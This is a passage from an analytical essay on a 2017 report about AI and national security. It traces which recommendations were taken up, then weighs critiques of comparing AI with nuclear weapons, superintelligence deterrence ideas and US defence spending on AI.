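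- **Catastrophic risk:** Officials should study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty, set up AI safety organisations in defence and intelligence, fund research on fail-safe systems, and look for technical defences against forgery.

Money for research came quickly. In September 2018 DARPA announced it would invest more than $2 billion in AI, and in 2019 both DARPA and IARPA were funding research on how attackers might deceive or corrupt machine-learning systems. This work is close to what Allen and Chan meant by counter-AI.

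The advice on safety organisations was followed less consistently. The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, but mainly to speed up the use of AI, with ethics and testing as part of the job. In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA) opened an AI Security Center, mainly to protect AI systems from theft and tampering. The US AI Safety Institute, announced the same year, was closer to the advice in name, but it was part of the Department of Commerce, and in 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of these bodies has had the kind of authority over military AI that Rickover had over reactors.

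The call for long-term analysis amounted to a call for a "RAND for AI". RAND is a research institute that grew out of a US Air Force project in the 1940s, and its analysts worked out much of the early theory of nuclear deterrence. In 2019 Jason Matheny, Allen and Chan's former client, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The center fits that description well, except that its initial $55 million came from a private foundation, Open Philanthropy, rather than the Pentagon. Three years later Matheny became president of RAND.

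Limits on AI have gone furthest on nuclear launch, one of the uses Allen and Chan thought governments might agree to rule out. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control such decisions. Both are policy statements without the force of a treaty, and neither gives one country a way to check what software another has put into its command system.

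For forgery, Allen and Chan named the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and both agencies eventually took up the problem. NIST published a survey of methods for labelling and detecting synthetic content in 2024, and the NSA issued joint guidance with allied agencies in 2025 on attaching records of origin to images and video. By then chatbots and image generators had made forgery a public concern, so the agencies had reason to act without the 2017 student report.

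### Influence or coincidence

Several of these efforts began before Allen and Chan published their advice. By 2016, DARPA was funding research on detecting manipulated images and video. An April 2017 memo created Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large effort to use machine learning on drone video. The Congressional Research Service reported that by late 2019 the US military had used AI in operations in Iraq and Syria. Because the Pentagon was already moving in the direction Allen and Chan recommended, these efforts may be better evidence of their judgement than of their influence.

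The report's influence is easier to trace through people's careers. Allen, one of its two authors, later helped to shape the Pentagon's AI policy as director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Matheny sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which preferred to compare AI with electricity. In its final report in 2021, the commission urged the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The US government made its own commitment in 2022.

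Any link from the 2017 report through Matheny to that commitment is speculative. Matheny had asked for the study because he already took the subject seriously, and people had worried for decades about machines launching nuclear missiles. The appointments put Allen and Matheny in positions to act on these ideas, but do not prove that the report changed anyone's mind or that either man owed his post to it.

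The clearest documented influence was in China. Allen says in a note to the CNAS report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an influential government think tank, summarised his study with Chan in a section of a September 2018 white paper. This shows that Chinese analysts read the study closely, though they paid similar attention to many American reports. The study cannot have inspired China's national AI plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017, the same month that Allen and Chan published.

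Parts of the white paper do echo their concerns. In the English excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the think tank lists military uses of AI among the risks to national security and recommends ethics research that would help "avoid an AI arms race between countries". Most of its proposals concern domestic matters such as privacy law, technical standards and training. In the same chapter, it also urges China to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative of international competition".

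## Is the comparison with nuclear weapons sound?

Critics have attacked the nuclear analogy since 2017, but few of them seem to have been answering Allen and Chan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) discusses the two by name, but as contributors to the research it reviews. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jon Lindsay wrote about AI and military power in general. Others were responding to people such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A sound argument against Altman's proposal may not apply to the 2017 report.

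### An engine rather than a weapon

Many critics think AI is the wrong kind of thing to compare with a nuclear weapon. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, called it an enabling technology, meaning one that has no single purpose and improves many other technologies. He described AI as "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon". A missile is built to damage a target, while AI can steer a drone, label the objects in its video and help a headquarters plan the next attack.

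Seven years later, Horowitz used this point against the nuclear analogy. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) wrote that AI is not a weapon and that its most common military uses would probably be tools such as decision support. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in March 2026, according to notes on his *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026). He was replying to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and had argued that the US government would destroy any private company that developed nuclear weapons. Patel thinks AI resembles industrialisation, with its thousands of uses, more than any single weapon. Allen and Thompson discussed the parallels and differences between AI and nuclear weapons in an interview that month, according to Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower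 Macs*.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) rejected every comparison it considered. Its 2021 *Final Report* opens with the words "No comfortable historical reference" and rules out the stealth bomber, the race to the moon and electricity, although it quotes Thomas Edison on electricity with approval. The commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has since compared AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called this comparison "more productive" than one with electricity or the printing press, arguing that the milder comparisons understate the danger to national security.

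Allen and Chan could accept most of what Horowitz says. They compared AI with aircraft and computers as well as nuclear weapons, and they also called it a general-purpose technology. AI could resemble an engine and still have a transformative impact. Without internal combustion there would have been no tanks or bombers, and armies would still have depended on railways and horses for their supplies. Horowitz's classification of AI therefore doesn't contradict Allen and Chan's prediction of how much it would change strategy. His objection applies far more strongly to the headlines that mentioned only nuclear weapons.

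An enabling technology such as AI changes war through many separate products, which affects how much weight each precedent deserves. Horowitz saw two possible outcomes. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, much as steel and chemicals spread among industrial countries in the late nineteenth century. If the most useful military systems need secret research or enormous computing power, the countries that already lead will pull further ahead. The early history of the bomb is little help in judging which outcome is more likely. Aircraft and computers are better guides because they had large civilian markets.

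### Uranium is scarce and software is not

Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because bombs need rare materials. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that civilian and military nuclear work are fairly easy to tell apart. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so a country that enriches uranium to that level reveals a military purpose. Civilian and military AI are harder to separate, since a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move across a border unnoticed, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has released it for download. Users can then remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. Companies also dominate AI development, having built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, compared with two built by governments.

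Nuclear deterrence is also a poor model for AI. Horowitz and Kahn describe the value of nuclear weapons as binary, because even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Klyman and Piliero observe that its advantages do not level off, which may make arms control harder. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, further warheads added little, so they could agree on limits. A country that already has better AI may always want to improve it further. Deterrence also requires an enemy to know what it faces. A nuclear test makes this clear, but a state that demonstrates a cyberweapon also shows its enemy which flaw to repair.

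Allen and Chan had already noted most of these differences and expected them to make AI harder to manage. Their eleven recommendations do not include an IAEA for AI. The objection therefore counts against policies that copy nuclear institutions but barely affects the forecast of AI's military impact.

Some researchers think even those policies have a better chance than critics think, because training the strongest models takes scarce chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips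 a developer needs.

Even where chip controls work, they do little to restrict models that anyone can already download. In early 2026, those models were only months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Non-proliferation has for decades kept most countries from getting nuclear weapons, but chip controls may delay the spread of many military uses of AI by less than a year.

### What researchers use the analogy for

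Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. The works acknowledge most of the differences above and add that AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to make governments agree on the danger. They also tend not to call the overall competition over AI an arms race, although they say military uses of AI could produce one.

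Hatz's main finding is that researchers can learn from the analogy even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Nuclear strategists left behind a precise vocabulary for deterrence and stability, and their failures also offer lessons. In one of the works she reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it suspected the plan would lock in American dominance, and they warn that rivals will not see similar proposals for AI as fair. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that AI developers who put off safety work until the last moment, trusting secrecy to keep rivals behind, would probably find that their secrets had leaked and they had no time left for that work.

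Nuclear history also makes it easier to discuss radical ideas for AI. On this point, Hatz cites Allen and Chan, who had drawn much the same lesson.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives only weak support to the comparison itself. Hatz included only works that engaged closely with the nuclear case and drew recommendations from it, so the 43 would not include a researcher who considered the analogy, found it useless and moved on. She also counts a mismatch as a gain, because it teaches us that a nuclear policy will not work for AI. By that standard no analogy could fail, and lessons from railways or antibiotics would be just as valid. None of this is evidence about whether AI's military impact will be as large as that of nuclear weapons.

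### Data and judgement in war

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay doubts that AI's success in business will carry over to war. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and argues that machine learning mainly automates prediction. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but it cannot determine whether a person would rather get wet or carry an umbrella. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

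Businesses can usually supply both, because they work in stable societies with common standards, reliable records and fairly clear goals. In war the enemy hides, lies and changes its methods. Wars are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and commanders and politicians disagree about their goals. Lindsay reviews eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set for tasks suited to machine learning, and finds that only one, tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war. He also revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that the software would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand.

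Lindsay expects automation to go furthest in the more bureaucratic parts of the military, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. The Iran war fits this expectation well. Maven greatly sped up the analysis, while the failures involved an outdated record and poor judgement about which strikes would help win the war.

Another part of Lindsay's argument looks weaker now than when he wrote it in 2023. One of the eight conditions is that the task must not need long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge. OpenAI's latest models can work for hours, without help, through a well-defended network they have not seen before.

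Aircraft are the best reply to the objection that AI's military impact depends on organisations, because theirs did too. In 1914 armed forces used them mostly for scouting. To do more with them, they had to build airfields, train mechanics, develop radio and radar, and decide whether bombers should serve the army or form a separate service. The United States had no independent air force until 1947. Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918 and saw mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. Allen and Chan counted aviation as transformative despite these delays, so the need for new organisations may affect when AI transforms war, and for whom, without preventing it.

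The Pentagon has begun this kind of change. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which was still under development when the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it in *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. Lindsay would add that officials and contractors have their own reasons to oversell AI.

AI also differs from aircraft in that an enemy may be able to make it fail without damaging it. A model trained to recognise an enemy's vehicles may fail once the enemy disguises them, and its operators may not notice. The reply also supports only the comparison with aviation, not the one with nuclear weapons. In August 1945 a few specially trained crews destroyed two cities, and they did not need good data or a reformed air force.

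### If superintelligence arrives

Horowitz and Lindsay both suspect that the nuclear comparison overstates AI's military impact, but it may understate the impact of superintelligence, if someone builds it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". The bomb was a single invention, and its owners still had to develop every other weapon at the usual pace. The owner of a superintelligence could develop several new weapons before its rivals had responded to the first.

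They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in anything short of nuclear war, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure all at once, but the rivals' nuclear weapons would still protect them from conquest. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome that protection too. At present no nuclear power can safely attack another, because some of the victim's submarines and mobile launchers would survive to retaliate. An AI system that located all of them, or ran a defence able to shoot down every missile, would remove the threat of retaliation.

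Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to sabotage the leading project before this happens, using anything from covert cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. They believe fear of sabotage could keep every state from trying for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

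The two situations differ more than the names suggest. Mutual assured destruction deters a state from using weapons it already has. The AI version is supposed to deter a state from finishing a weapon. This is closer to Iran's position before June 2025, when the threat of attack had failed to resolve the dispute and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Sabotage also requires a fairly good idea of how close the rival is to finishing, and progress in software is much harder to see from outside than an enrichment plant.

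Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, and that AI would then have the binary value they say it lacks now. But they call superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept", and note that AI is already strategically valuable without it. Their point that it is unproven is weaker now than it was in June 2025, because AI agents now complete nearly half of some research tasks at OpenAI without help. The ambiguity is still a problem for any plan to deter superintelligence, because a government would have to decide at what point in AI's gradual progress to start bombing data centres. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast complains more broadly that debates too often centre on "superweapons" which people have "lazily pattern-matched to the nuclear era".

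Physical limits would also slow things down. A superintelligence might need only an afternoon to design a way to track submarines, but someone would still have to put sensors in the oceans, and factories would need years to build a complete missile defence. Rivals could use that time to respond. Cyberweapons need no factories, so the sudden advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues fear is most plausible with them, at the lower of their two levels.

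If superintelligence arrived, Allen and Chan's phrase "at least equally impactful" would look cautious. Their four historical cases would also be much less useful as guides, because none of those technologies could invent new technologies itself.

### Nuclear weapons and AI in the budget

Allen and Chan's measure includes spending, which allows a rough numerical comparison. According to the 2017 report, nuclear weapons accounted for 31% of US defence spending and 11% of all federal spending from 1940 to 1996.

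The nearest equivalent for AI is in the Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and similar systems with special forces, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The group had $225.9 million the year before, so its budget would grow about 240-fold.

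| | Amount | Share of US defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1940–1996 | | 31% |
| Autonomous warfare group, 2026 | $0.23 billion | 0.02% |
| Autonomous warfare group, 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |
| All drones and counter-drone systems, 2027 request | $75 billion | 5% |
| Amount needed to match the nuclear share, 2027 | $465 billion | 31% |

Measured this way, autonomy's share would be less than an eighth of the nuclear share. Autonomy would get under 1% of all federal spending, which now exceeds $7 trillion a year. Even these shares depend on Congress. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion total relies on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures, rather than on the usual annual bills.

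The $54.6 billion is a poor measure of AI spending. It includes much that isn't AI. DefenseScoop describes an almost identical sum, $53.6 billion, as money for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics under attack, so part of it will go to motors and airframes. It also leaves out AI spending elsewhere. MeriTalk's *White House Proposes $1.5T Defense Budget for 2027* lists separate funding for new AI technologies, AI infrastructure and GenAI.mil, the military's generative-AI service, and the intelligence agencies' spending is largely secret. Even if the missing items were as large as the whole request for the autonomous warfare group, the share of the defense budget would still be only about 7%.

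Timing matters more, because the nuclear figure is an average over more than half a century, most of it after the United States had started to build thousands of warheads and the bombers, missiles and submarines to carry them. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, less than 1% of what the country spent on the Second World War. Someone judging the bomb by its share of the 1945 budget would have thought it a minor weapon.

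The largest omission is private money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. That is seven times the funding requested for the autonomous warfare group, and not far below the $465 billion that would match the nuclear share. It is also over 1% of American GDP, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at 0.4%.

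It would be wrong to count all of this as military spending, since most of those data centres serve office workers, shoppers and advertisers, but ignoring it would also be misleading. The US government had to pay for nearly everything itself to get atomic bombs, while it can buy access to AI that investors and commercial customers have mostly paid for. AI's small share of the defence budget may mean that it matters less than nuclear weapons did, or only that it costs the Pentagon less. Allen and Chan's measure covers the resources of the national security community, and by that measure AI is still far behind nuclear weapons. However, computers never took close to 31% of the defence budget either, and Allen and Chan counted them as transformative.
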